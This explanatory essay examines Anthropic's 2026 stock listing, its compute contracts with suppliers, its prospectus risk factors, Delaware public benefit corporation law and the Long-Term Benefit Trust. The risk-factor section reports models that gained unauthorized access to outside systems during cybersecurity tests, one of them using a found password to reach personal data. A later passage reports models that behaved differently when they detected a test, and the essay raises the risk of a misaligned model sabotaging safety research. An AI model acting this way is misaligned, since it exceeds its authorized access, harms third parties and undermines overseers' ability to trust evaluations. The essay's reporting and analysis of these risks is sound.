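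Anthropic's clearest dependence is on SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business and a direct rival, which had no part in the $26 billion share sale. SpaceXAI has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing capacity that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. Zinner reports that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027. SpaceXAI could then take away a large amount of Anthropic's compute in three months, but Anthropic could also leave if the terms became unacceptable.

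Broadcom would have more power if Anthropic were already in trouble. According to KSL, if Anthropic missed certain payments or broke certain other terms, a large part of its rent could fall due at once, and it might be unable to use the $42 billion of notes to pay it. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. After such a breach, Broadcom could demand changes in return for more time, as creditors often do. Nothing suggests that Broadcom has been in a position to do this.

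Suppliers can also depend on the lab. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments equals about 39% of revenue at Broadcom and 63% at SpaceX, but only about 4% at Google's parent company, 2% at Microsoft and 1.5% at Amazon. Broadcom has another reason to keep Anthropic in business. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are providing $63 billion to buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom is guaranteeing part of the chips' later value (Broadcom, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion*, 2026). If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold cheaply, Broadcom could lose billions.

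Google could survive a dispute more easily, since it would lose only a small part of its revenue, but its stake gives it a reason to avoid one. If Anthropic's share price fell 10% from the offer price, Google would lose almost $15 billion, close to what Anthropic has committed to pay it in an average year. Amazon would lose about $16 billion. The two companies might still put pressure on Anthropic, but mostly in ways they expected to raise its value or to help their own AI businesses by more than they lost on their stakes.

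Zinner rightly points out that these contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But a contract can influence a lab even if the supplier never makes a demand. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments of about $276 billion over the next seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end an agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

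A mission guardian can do little about this. If the Long-Term Benefit Trust replaced its directors at Anthropic, the company would still owe the same payments. If the new directors withdrew Anthropic's models from sale for six months because of a safety problem, Anthropic would owe Google and Amazon about $14 billion for that period, assuming the minimum payments were spread evenly, while much of its income had stopped. It could afford that with the cash it raised in 2026, but it would have a much harder time if the pause lasted for years or came after it had spent the money on data centers.

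## What going public changes

People who buy shares on a stock exchange can't negotiate private terms as Amazon and Google did, so US law protects them by making the company publish its accounts and risks. These rules affect who learns of a lab's decision about how carefully to test a model and who can sue over it, but they leave the decision to the lab.

### From a confidential draft to the first trade

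A company that wants to list in the US writes a registration statement, Form S-1, most of which is the prospectus. It can first send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft, as Anthropic did on June 1, 2026. The SEC's staff reply with questions, and the company revises the draft. Rivals and the public can't see the draft at this stage, and the company can still decide not to list. Anthropic announced only that it now had "the option to go public", and had not yet set a price or a number of shares.

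From this point the law restricts a company's publicity if it might stir up demand before buyers can read the prospectus. That could discourage a chief executive from talking about AI at all, including its dangers. Amodei still spoke up in September, in the middle of the process, urging the AI industry to slow down.

The prospectus must be public for at least 15 days before the road show, in which managers present the company to large investors. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26 and added its third-quarter results on November 2. The SEC checks whether a company has disclosed what the rules require, but does not judge whether it is a good investment. Anthropic must state on the cover that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the prospectus. Passing the review is therefore not evidence that a lab's safety practices are adequate.

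Banks called underwriters collect orders during the road show and help set the price. Anthropic planned to charge $70 to $78 a share and settled on $83 on November 18, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The SEC declared the registration effective the same day, and trading began the next day. In the company's video for investors, Amodei said Anthropic had to manage AI's risks carefully while delivering its benefits and running a viable business.

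Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares for about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and existing shareholders who sold some of their stock received the rest. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, including proceeds from the private sale of Class N stock.

Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, even though US stock indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic would have raised $15.6 billion more if it had sold its shares at that closing price, or $6.5 billion more at the next day's close of $88.91. Neither closing price changed the amount Anthropic raised, because those trades were between investors.

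### What the accounts showed

A private company can choose which figures to release. Until October 2026, Anthropic's best-known figure was its run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year), which stood at $47 billion in May. Before the public filing, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* pointed out that no public document yet contained independently audited figures on the company's growth or margins.

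The prospectus put second-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion, which annualizes to about $46 billion, so the run-rate figure had been roughly accurate. The quarterly accounts are also unaudited, but the company is legally liable for them. The table uses figures from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The table's first row is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

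| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $974 million profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $567 million loss |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, but the company still reported a loss. It attributed the loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches donations. Without the donation charge, it would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

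A manager who wanted the next quarter to look better could cut the donation program or sign longer compute contracts, though longer contracts would tie Anthropic even more closely to its suppliers. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between its first filing and the amendment.

Quarterly reporting can also lead investors to react badly to a delay that does a company no long-term harm. Suppose Ines has listed her hearing-aid company, and analysts who publish forecasts for investors expect it to sell 30,000 pairs in the quarter ending in March. In mid-March she finds a fault that takes three weeks to fix, and 5,000 sales slip into April. Her sales for the year are unchanged, but the company reports only 25,000 pairs for the quarter. Some investors suspect that demand is falling and sell their shares. If Ines expects that reaction,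 she may be tempted to ship the faulty hearing aids.

Anthropic's revenue could fall faster than its costs. Customers who had been with the company for a year were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as they had twelve months earlier. But Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that customers can also cut their usage quickly, while many of the company's compute payments are fixed.

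Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but most of that was the non-cash charge on Amazon's notes. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow over the same six months at positive $3.9 billion.

### Risk factors and the lawsuits behind them

Every prospectus lists risk factors, the events that could make the investment lose money. If a registration statement misstates or leaves out something important, buyers can sue for their losses, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. For later statements, such as an interview or a quarterly report, shareholders generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

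Clear warnings help companies defend against claims that they misled investors, so companies warn about nearly everything. US courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by calling a risk hypothetical after it has already happened, so companies have a reason to disclose past incidents. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words. Mills compares this with 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum.

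**Safety and profit.** The risk factors describe a dispute in which Anthropic's principles have already hurt its business. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or choose competitors. Anthropic also acknowledges the opposite danger. Its success depends on having the best models, and their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

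**Catastrophic risk.** Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says people inside the company share this concern. Misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could do harm at scale with no human involved. The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

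**AI that speeds up AI research.** Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could sabotage that work. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a flaw in one model could also pass into the models it helps to build and compound from one to the next. Anthropic adds that it may not notice a sharp acceleration "until after it has occurred".

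In the November 2 amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that, by its own estimates, it might "imminently" reach the point its Responsible Scaling Policy defines as dramatically faster progress due to AI. Rijo reports that this would trigger extra safety rules. The first version of the prospectus, a week earlier, did not contain the warning. A private lab could have kept such an estimate to itself, so this is probably the best example of the public learning something useful about safety because of a listing.

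### Whether the prospectus plays the danger down

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem. In his view, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. Carpenter mocks the euphemisms. According to one passage, Anthropic's ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected" if it fails to control flaws that spread from model to model.

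Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out the risks to everyone else. He keeps a register of harms from AI and finds that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions people losing their skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for people who are exposed to AI's harms but don't own shares.

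Companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks in a prospectus, according to Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida and is cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) attributes Anthropic's warnings to securities law, which requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. A risk factor explains how an event could hurt the investment, so the prospectus presents even human extinction as a risk to the business.

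That is a fair answer to Chakravorti, who grants that the prospectus does its usual job with "unusual zeal" and whose real objection is to what the law requires. It is a weaker answer to Mowshowitz, because Anthropic could still have told investors plainly that it would accept a long and expensive delay even if its rivals carried on. Such a statement would have made it harder for disappointed shareholders to sue, though it might also have lowered the share price. If Mowshowitz has read the document correctly, Anthropic gave investors many warnings about what AI might do but told them little about what it would give up to prevent it.

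Liability may make labs less frank over time. Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", and a cautious lawyer would advise its managers to say less, or to promise only what nobody can measure. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that experts already think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. She also recalls that Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, where the words had no legal force. So far Amodei has continued to speak openly since the listing, and he announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model eleven days after trading began.

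### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI submitted its own confidential draft by June 2026 but had not filed publicly by early December, so outsiders still can't read its audited accounts or risk factors. It can wait as long as it likes to file publicly, and its expected date has slipped several times.

In June, Altman told staff he expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year", according to *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report* (The News International, 2026). By the end of that month, he was reportedly considering a delay to 2027 in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In August, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

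In September, Sam Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of moving fast and irresponsibly. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) takes the safety fears seriously but wonders whether they are easier to talk about than OpenAI's present concerns.

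The dates support some of that doubt. OpenAI was already discussing a 2027 IPO in June and August, before Coxon resigned, so the September alarm can't be the whole explanation. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The latest press reports suggest the IPO will happen in the first half of that year.

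While OpenAI stays private, it doesn't have to explain a bad quarter to the whole market. But it has to raise any new money from private investors, who were slow to fill its round of up to $20 billion. Anthropic raised almost six times as much in November.

### Short-term pressure and financial independence

Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, and the directors have a duty to weigh more than money. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, therefore overstates the legal position in arguing that a listed Anthropic will answer to its shareholders "first and foremost". The more realistic worry is that managers will spend more time justifying caution to people who see it mainly as a cost. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or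 limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models.

Going public also makes employees' shares easier to sell. Employees of a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges it. After an IPO, they typically wait several months and can then sell whenever they like, at a price they can check every day. Some will care more about the share price as a result, but an engineer who has sold enough stock to live on can also afford to resign over a safety dispute.

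Index funds may steady the price somewhat. They buy every company on a list in fixed proportions and don't sell shares in one just because its managers delayed a model. Axios expected Anthropic to benefit from going public after SpaceX, because investors would by then have seen how new rules for adding companies to indexes worked in practice. How much these funds can steady Anthropic's price is uncertain, since only about 8% of its issued shares were in the public offering, and modest buying or selling can move a price a long way when few shares change hands.

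Anthropic lost 8.5% of its value between its first and second closing prices, or about $149 billion using the share count behind its $1.5 trillion valuation. That is almost nine times the $17 billion cost of a complete six-week halt in progress in the earlier illustration. With swings this large, managers would struggle to tell whether investors had punished them for a safety decision. They might stop worrying about the share price, or grow nervous about anything that could start another fall.

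The case for listing is that it frees a lab from a few powerful backers. In the summer, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that an IPO would strengthen shareholders' claims but reduce Anthropic's reliance on companies such as Google and Amazon. The second prediction has largely come true for funding. The public offering raised 78% of the $117.6 billion in new money, from buyers who have no contract with Anthropic that they could use to pressure it.

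The new cash also means Anthropic could tolerate a low share price for a long time before running short of money. Added to the $131 billion it already had, it brings the total to about $248 billion, which would cover more than half of what the company has agreed to spend by the end of 2030, even without revenue. But Anthropic still needs Google's and Amazon's chips, which it couldn't replace quickly however much money shareholders provided.

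Disclosure helps less directly. Outsiders can now examine Anthropic's supplier contracts, except for the terms the company blacked out. If a supplier tried to use its contract against the company, journalists and regulators would know which documents to check. But the rules only require a company to reveal what matters to investors, so a dangerous result in a laboratory test might never become public if it didn't threaten profits.

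For now, independence looks like the larger effect, mostly because Anthropic sold so many shares at once, but it may fade as the company spends the cash. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the "real test" will come when public benefit becomes costly.

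## The public benefit corporation and its duty to balance

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law, so their directors may accept lower profits to serve a public purpose. It is less clear whether the law ever requires them to do so. Delaware's statute is short, and no Delaware court had ruled on these directors' duties until July 2026.

### What directors must do

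To become a PBC, a company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines this as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than the shareholders. Anthropic's named benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

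The statute doesn't rank these interests. Suppose the charter of Ines's hearing-aid company names affordable hearing as its public benefit. A board that keeps the price at $200 plainly serves that purpose. But a board that raises the price to $2,000 could argue that the profits will pay for a second factory and, in ten years, a $50 hearing aid. A judge would probably accept either decision.

Judges have little choice, because the statute contains a safe harbor that protects any director who meets its conditions. Directors must have informed themselves and have no conflict of interest, and their decision can't be one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) finds this protection very similar to what directors of ordinary companies have. Unless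 the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict who fail to balance the three interests have not acted disloyally or in bad faith, so the company can excuse them from paying damages.

At least every two years, a PBC must also send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The board picks the objectives and standards, and the law doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is online, and its five headings range from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Progress on aims that broad is much harder to measure than profit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay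 that people immersed in Silicon Valley, where many sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, might not even ask the right questions about that work.

### Why the public can't sue

Anthropic's purpose is to benefit humanity, but most people can't enforce it. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. In Dammann's example, a company's charter promises to support economic development in a particular city, but the city can't sue if the company does nothing for it. One likely reason for this rule is that the alternative would be unworkable. If everyone affected by AI could sue Anthropic, any competitor or campaigner could challenge almost any decision in court.

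Only shareholders can sue over the balance. At a private company, they must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. Once the company is listed on a national exchange, a lower threshold of $2 million worth of shares applies. Anthropic's listing therefore reduced the threshold to $2 million from 2% of its issued shares, which was worth about $22 billion at the offer price. Only a few of its largest investors could have reached that amount. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of it would cost about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation.

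An advocacy group with $2 million could now buy Anthropic shares and sue to defend the company's mission. It would normally need to have owned the shares when the board made the disputed decision. It would also struggle to win any money, since shareholders often lose nothing when a company neglects the public, so the directors might have little to fear. Most shareholders who lose money over a safety decision will lose it because the company was too careful. Most people with standing to enforce the duty therefore have a financial reason to want it interpreted narrowly.

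### How a company gives the status up

When Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, an ordinary company needed the approval of 90% of its shares to become one. The state lowered this to two-thirds in 2015 and abolished the special requirement in 2020. A company now needs only an ordinary charter amendment, approved by its board and a majority of the outstanding voting shares. By default, the same vote turns a PBC back into an ordinary company. In 2025 Sam Altman defended OpenAI's plan to become a PBC by saying that Anthropic and xAI already were, although xAI had quietly dropped the status by then.

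Anthropic's public shareholders couldn't force the company to drop its PBC status, because the founders control the general vote and the board would have to approve the change first. But that protection comes from Anthropic's unusual share classes. A PBC with one class of stock and an ordinary board could lose its status as soon as most of its shareholders and directors wanted to drop it.

### A takeover bid far above the company's value

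Legal scholars often explain the form by imagining a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example when he spoke to Ortutay. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis believed that refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a PBC could have considered the sale's effect on public debate.

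The rule behind this example is the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case. Once the directors of an ordinary company decide to sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available. Gadinis simplifies a little, because a board that hasn't decided to sell has more room to turn a bidder away. That board would still have to defend the refusal as good for shareholders in the long run, which gets harder as the price rises.

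Suppose advisers value Ines's company at $10 a share and the board has decided to sell. One bidder offers $20 and plans to raise prices tenfold, while another offers $15 and promises to keep hearing aids affordable. If both offers were equally certain to go through, an ordinary board would have to take the $20, but a PBC's board could take the $15. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), some lawyers call this a "sweet pill", a play on the "poison pill" that companies use against unwanted buyers.

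The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, endorsed this view in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* on July 29, 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends money to international students, had run short of cash. Two of its lenders held $108.9 million of its debt and about 25.5% of its stock. They offered new financing that would let them convert what they were owed into shares at $2.25 each, well below the price in MPower's 2021 funding round. The deal would leave them with about 85% of the company. A committee of three independent directors approved it. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee hadn't made a serious effort to find a better deal.

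Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. He reasoned that *Revlon* does not set the duties of a PBC's board, because directors can't be required both to balance three interests and to pursue only the highest price. The plaintiffs had accepted that the committee was independent. To show that the directors were uninformed, they would have had to allege a failure to look into all three interests. But their complaint was entirely about shareholders' money, and it used the words "public benefit" once, to describe what kind of company MPower was.

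Greco and Guarnera (2026) note in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that Cook left open whether courts should apply a stricter test when a PBC changes hands. Under that test, courts would consider whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco add in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that Cook suggested MPower's committee would have passed such a test. Morrison Foerster cautions that the dismissal rested on the safe harbor, so future courts don't have to follow what Cook wrote about *Revlon*.

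The ruling weakens the case that the public benefit form will restrain investors. The safe harbor protected a board that had let two large creditors take control, and nobody had to prove that the deal was good for students. The deal may well have helped them, since the lender could not have kept making loans if it had gone bankrupt. But a lab short of cash could use the same defense if it accepted harsh terms from a supplier or an investor.

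The example also leaves out the shareholders' votes. If Twitter had been a PBC, its board would have had a defense in court for rejecting Musk, but he could still have asked shareholders to replace the directors with ones who would accept his offer.

### A costly decision to withhold a model

Suppose a lab has finished a model that could bring in $5 billion over the next six months. Tests suggest the model would also help criminals break into hospitals' computers, and the safety team wants to spend those six months fixing the problem.

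The board of an ordinary company could agree to wait. Dammann points out that even scholars who think Delaware law puts shareholders first accept that boards have wide latitude to protect other people, as long as they can present this as good for shareholders in the long run. That would be easy here, because attacks on hospitals could ruin the lab's reputation and bring lawsuits. PBC status matters when no such argument is available. If the directors believed that nobody would trace the attacks to their model, an ordinary board would have trouble justifying the lost $5 billion. A PBC's board could record in its minutes that shareholders would lose the money for good and that protecting patients was worth it.

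The safe harbor would equally protect a decision to release the model immediately. The directors might read the test results, consider the hospitals, and conclude that the revenue would pay for safety research that protects more people later. A shareholder challenging them would have to show that they had a conflict of interest, hadn't informed themselves, or had done something no sensible person would approve.

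Anthropic's founders write in their prospectus letter that the company held back its most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) credits Anthropic with being clear about its reasons. The public benefit corporation statute made the delay easier to defend, but it would probably also have protected a decision to release the model without waiting.

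Gadinis thinks Anthropic is weakest at monitoring its own failures. He writes that insiders at Enron and FTX knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. Anthropic itself warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment. These limits are also a problem for the legal test, because a board that has read everything its staff gave it can be informed in the statute's sense and still not know what a model will do.

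### Permission or obligation

Under the statute, the board "shall" manage the company in a manner that balances the three interests. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises many corporate boards, concludes from *Drakes Landing* that directors "can and must" do so. When OpenAI completed its recapitalization in 2025, it announced that a PBC is "required to advance its stated mission". That overstates Delaware's default rule, under which directors must weigh the mission against other interests and may sometimes decide against it. OpenAI's own directors have a stricter duty on safety than the statute imposes.

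Other scholars think the form mainly permits managers to weigh other interests alongside profit. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, observe that Delaware doesn't specify how to strike the balance, so lawyers generally interpret the form as giving managers more flexibility. They conclude that a PBC won't necessarily operate any differently from an ordinary company. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, find that PBCs have to name a social purpose, but that control is divided in much the same way as in other companies.

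Directors have an obligation to consider the public, and a board that never discussed the public's interests would be taking a legal risk. But the obligation applies much more to their process than to the decisions they reach. It may be weaker after *Drakes Landing*. Morrison Foerster reads the court's reasoning as suggesting that directors could defend themselves by showing that they had considered any one of the three interests, though the firm advises boards to document that they considered all three.

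If the law leaves the choice to directors, who appoints them matters a great deal. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object that Anthropic and OpenAI raise billions from investors who want profits, then let "self-appointed individuals" override those investors and decide how much profit to give up. They think the resulting tension may be unmanageable. *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the *Harvard Law Review*, raises the opposite worry, that the mission will lose out to profit. It cites Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, backed by Microsoft and the staff, as a sign that the company may already have drifted from its early commitments. OpenAI wasn't yet a PBC, but a duty to balance would not have stopped employees from threatening to leave.

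### The record of listed benefit corporations

In February 2017, Laureate Education became the first PBC to go public. Other public PBCs include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva, which became a PBC in 2021, eight years after its IPO. All four are far smaller than Anthropic.

Dammann wanted to know whether PBCs use their charters to make up for the weaknesses in the statute. He collected the charters of all 19 PBCs that had been publicly traded by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet bought a business. He had financial data for 17 of them and matched each of those with 20 ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been listed for as long.

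| Protection for the public purpose | Listed PBCs that had it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| A supermajority vote to drop PBC status | 4 |
| Classes of common stock with different voting rights | 9 |
| At least one of these two | 11 |
| Certification of the company or its subsidiaries by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses social impact | 12 |
| Any of the above | 16 |
| Terms that make it easier for shareholders to enforce the purpose in court | 0 |

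A dislike of supermajority votes probably doesn't explain why so few PBCs required one to change their PBC status, since 13 of the 15 companies without that requirement did require a supermajority to change other parts of their charters. PBCs also did as much as ordinary companies to limit shareholder lawsuits, and they were not significantly more likely to shield their directors from shareholder pressure.

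Dammann reads these results fairly hopefully. Most of the law firms that took these companies public had never handled a listed PBC before, and those with more experience tended to write stronger protections, so he thinks lawmakers should wait before tightening the rules. His study covers what companies wrote in their charters, though, and doesn't show whether any of them gave up profits for their purpose. A B Lab certificate describes a company's conduct only up to the date the certificate was issued.

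To study how private investors respond to PBCs, Chen and Mezzanotti identified more than 6,000 registered in Delaware by the end of 2024 and matched them to venture capital records. Within three years of founding, 11.2% of PBC startups had raised venture capital, compared with 5.6% of ordinary startups. Among companies that converted to PBCs and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted after the first investment, when their investors could usually have vetoed the change.

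Investors might like PBCs because they share the companies' aims, or because they expect PBC status to cost them little. Chen and Mezzanotti find more support for the first explanation. Funds with stated social goals were more likely to back PBCs, and investment in PBCs fell in states that limited public pension funds' ability to consider such goals. But PBCs that raised venture capital also did at least as well as comparable companies when their investors sold, so on average those investors don't seem to have given up much in returns for the mission.

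Neither study covers a company that had to choose between its public purpose and billions of dollars of revenue. In Dammann's sample, the most common protection in the charters was a share structure that gives some holders, usually the founders, extra votes. He notes that this keeps a company to its purpose only as long as the founders support that purpose. Anthropic's founders have shares of this kind, but they do not elect most of the board.

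## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, although its trustees own no part of the company. When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it called the arrangement an experiment that it wasn't ready to recommend to others. The trust has since gained the right to fill four of the seven board seats, but it has often been slow to do so.

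### What a purpose trust is

In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds property for the benefit of other people. If Ines put some of her hearing-aid shares in a trust for her two children, the trustee would have to manage them for the children, who could sue if the trustee took the dividends for personal use. A charitable trust serves a purpose that the law recognizes as charitable, such as relieving poverty. Its trustees answer to a public official, usually the state's attorney general, who can take them to court.

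Like a charitable trust, a purpose trust serves a purpose instead of particular people, but the purpose doesn't have to be charitable. Courts traditionally refused to recognize purpose trusts because nobody could hold the trustees to their duty, though they made a few exceptions, such as trusts to care for a grave or a pet. Delaware allows purpose trusts by statute and lets whoever creates one specify in the trust document who can enforce it.

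Ines could therefore give the share that elects her board to a trust whose purpose is to keep hearing aids affordable while paying investors a fair return. A charity would suit that purpose poorly, because charities aren't supposed to look after investors' profits. Anthropic's trust has a similarly mixed purpose. Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design and draft it as Anthropic's outside lawyers. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they explain that the trustees must ensure that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. By the lawyers' account, the trustees have a duty to balance safety against profit, much as the directors do, and may not simply put safety first.

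Under the trust agreement, Anthropic can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Such a group could sue trustees for neglecting the mission, but investors have more reason to sue them for neglecting profits. The general public, whose long-term benefit the mission is meant to serve, cannot enforce the trust.

### Why the founders wanted a trust

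Anthropic's founders wanted directors to answer to someone besides shareholders, but they also wanted investors to make money. According to Morley and colleagues, the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, so they needed a structure under which investors would still fund the company.

Anthropic describes the trust as a different kind of stockholder. Ordinary stockholders can vote to replace a director they think has been too cautious, and the trust can use the same power to replace one who has been too reckless. Its trustees lose nothing if caution lowers the share price.

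The 2021 plan provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic looked for trustees and had lawyers and scholars search for ways someone could get around the structure. It then gave the trust its power in stages. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best when few people have to agree on a decision, and that it needs more checks as its effects on society grow. The delay also gave the company time to correct mistakes in the design before the trust controlled a majority of the board.

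### How the trust elects directors

The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which only it holds. Anthropic's board had five seats in 2023, and the trust could initially fill one of them. It would gain a second and then a third as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. The company later enlarged the board to seven seats, so a majority now requires four.

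The trust can also remove the directors it elects, which gives them a reason to listen to the trustees once in office. The number of Class T shares does not affect this power. The trust held 1,000 until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one, as loops noted. In 2023 the shares carried a very small financial claim, which they have since lost.

When Anthropic created Class T, it also created a board seat for investors who joined in that year's funding round or later. Investors therefore gained a director of their own while accepting that the trust would eventually choose most of the others.

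### Choosing the trustees

The trust has places for five voting trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have elected their own successors since then. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment, but they make the final choice. A Delaware trust company serves as an additional, administrative trustee, with narrow duties that keep the arrangement under Delaware law.

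Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a form of accountability, because the other trustees must decide each year whether to keep a trustee. Short terms could also make it easier to drop a trustee who has become awkward for the company, if the other trustees are friendly with its managers.

The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, and the company describes them as independent of its managers and investors. A trustee would therefore lose no money by supporting a delay that halved the share price. But trustees can still have personal reasons to stay on good terms with the company, as one trustee's later career shows.

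### Notice, information and advice

Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain acts that could significantly change the company or its business. Under the charter in force before the IPO, these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model or of a majority of the company's shares, according to loops. Anthropic has called the notice requirements "protective provisions", but they are weaker than the investor vetoes that term usually describes. If Anthropic told the trustees it was about to hand a powerful model to another company, they could object and replace directors who ignored them, but they couldn't veto the transfer.

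The trustees can also request any information or resources that are reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when a request would involve clearly unreasonable expense or effort. The right is broad, but to use it the trustees need to know what to ask for. If a safety team finds something alarming and nobody tells the trustees, they may have no reason to request the results.

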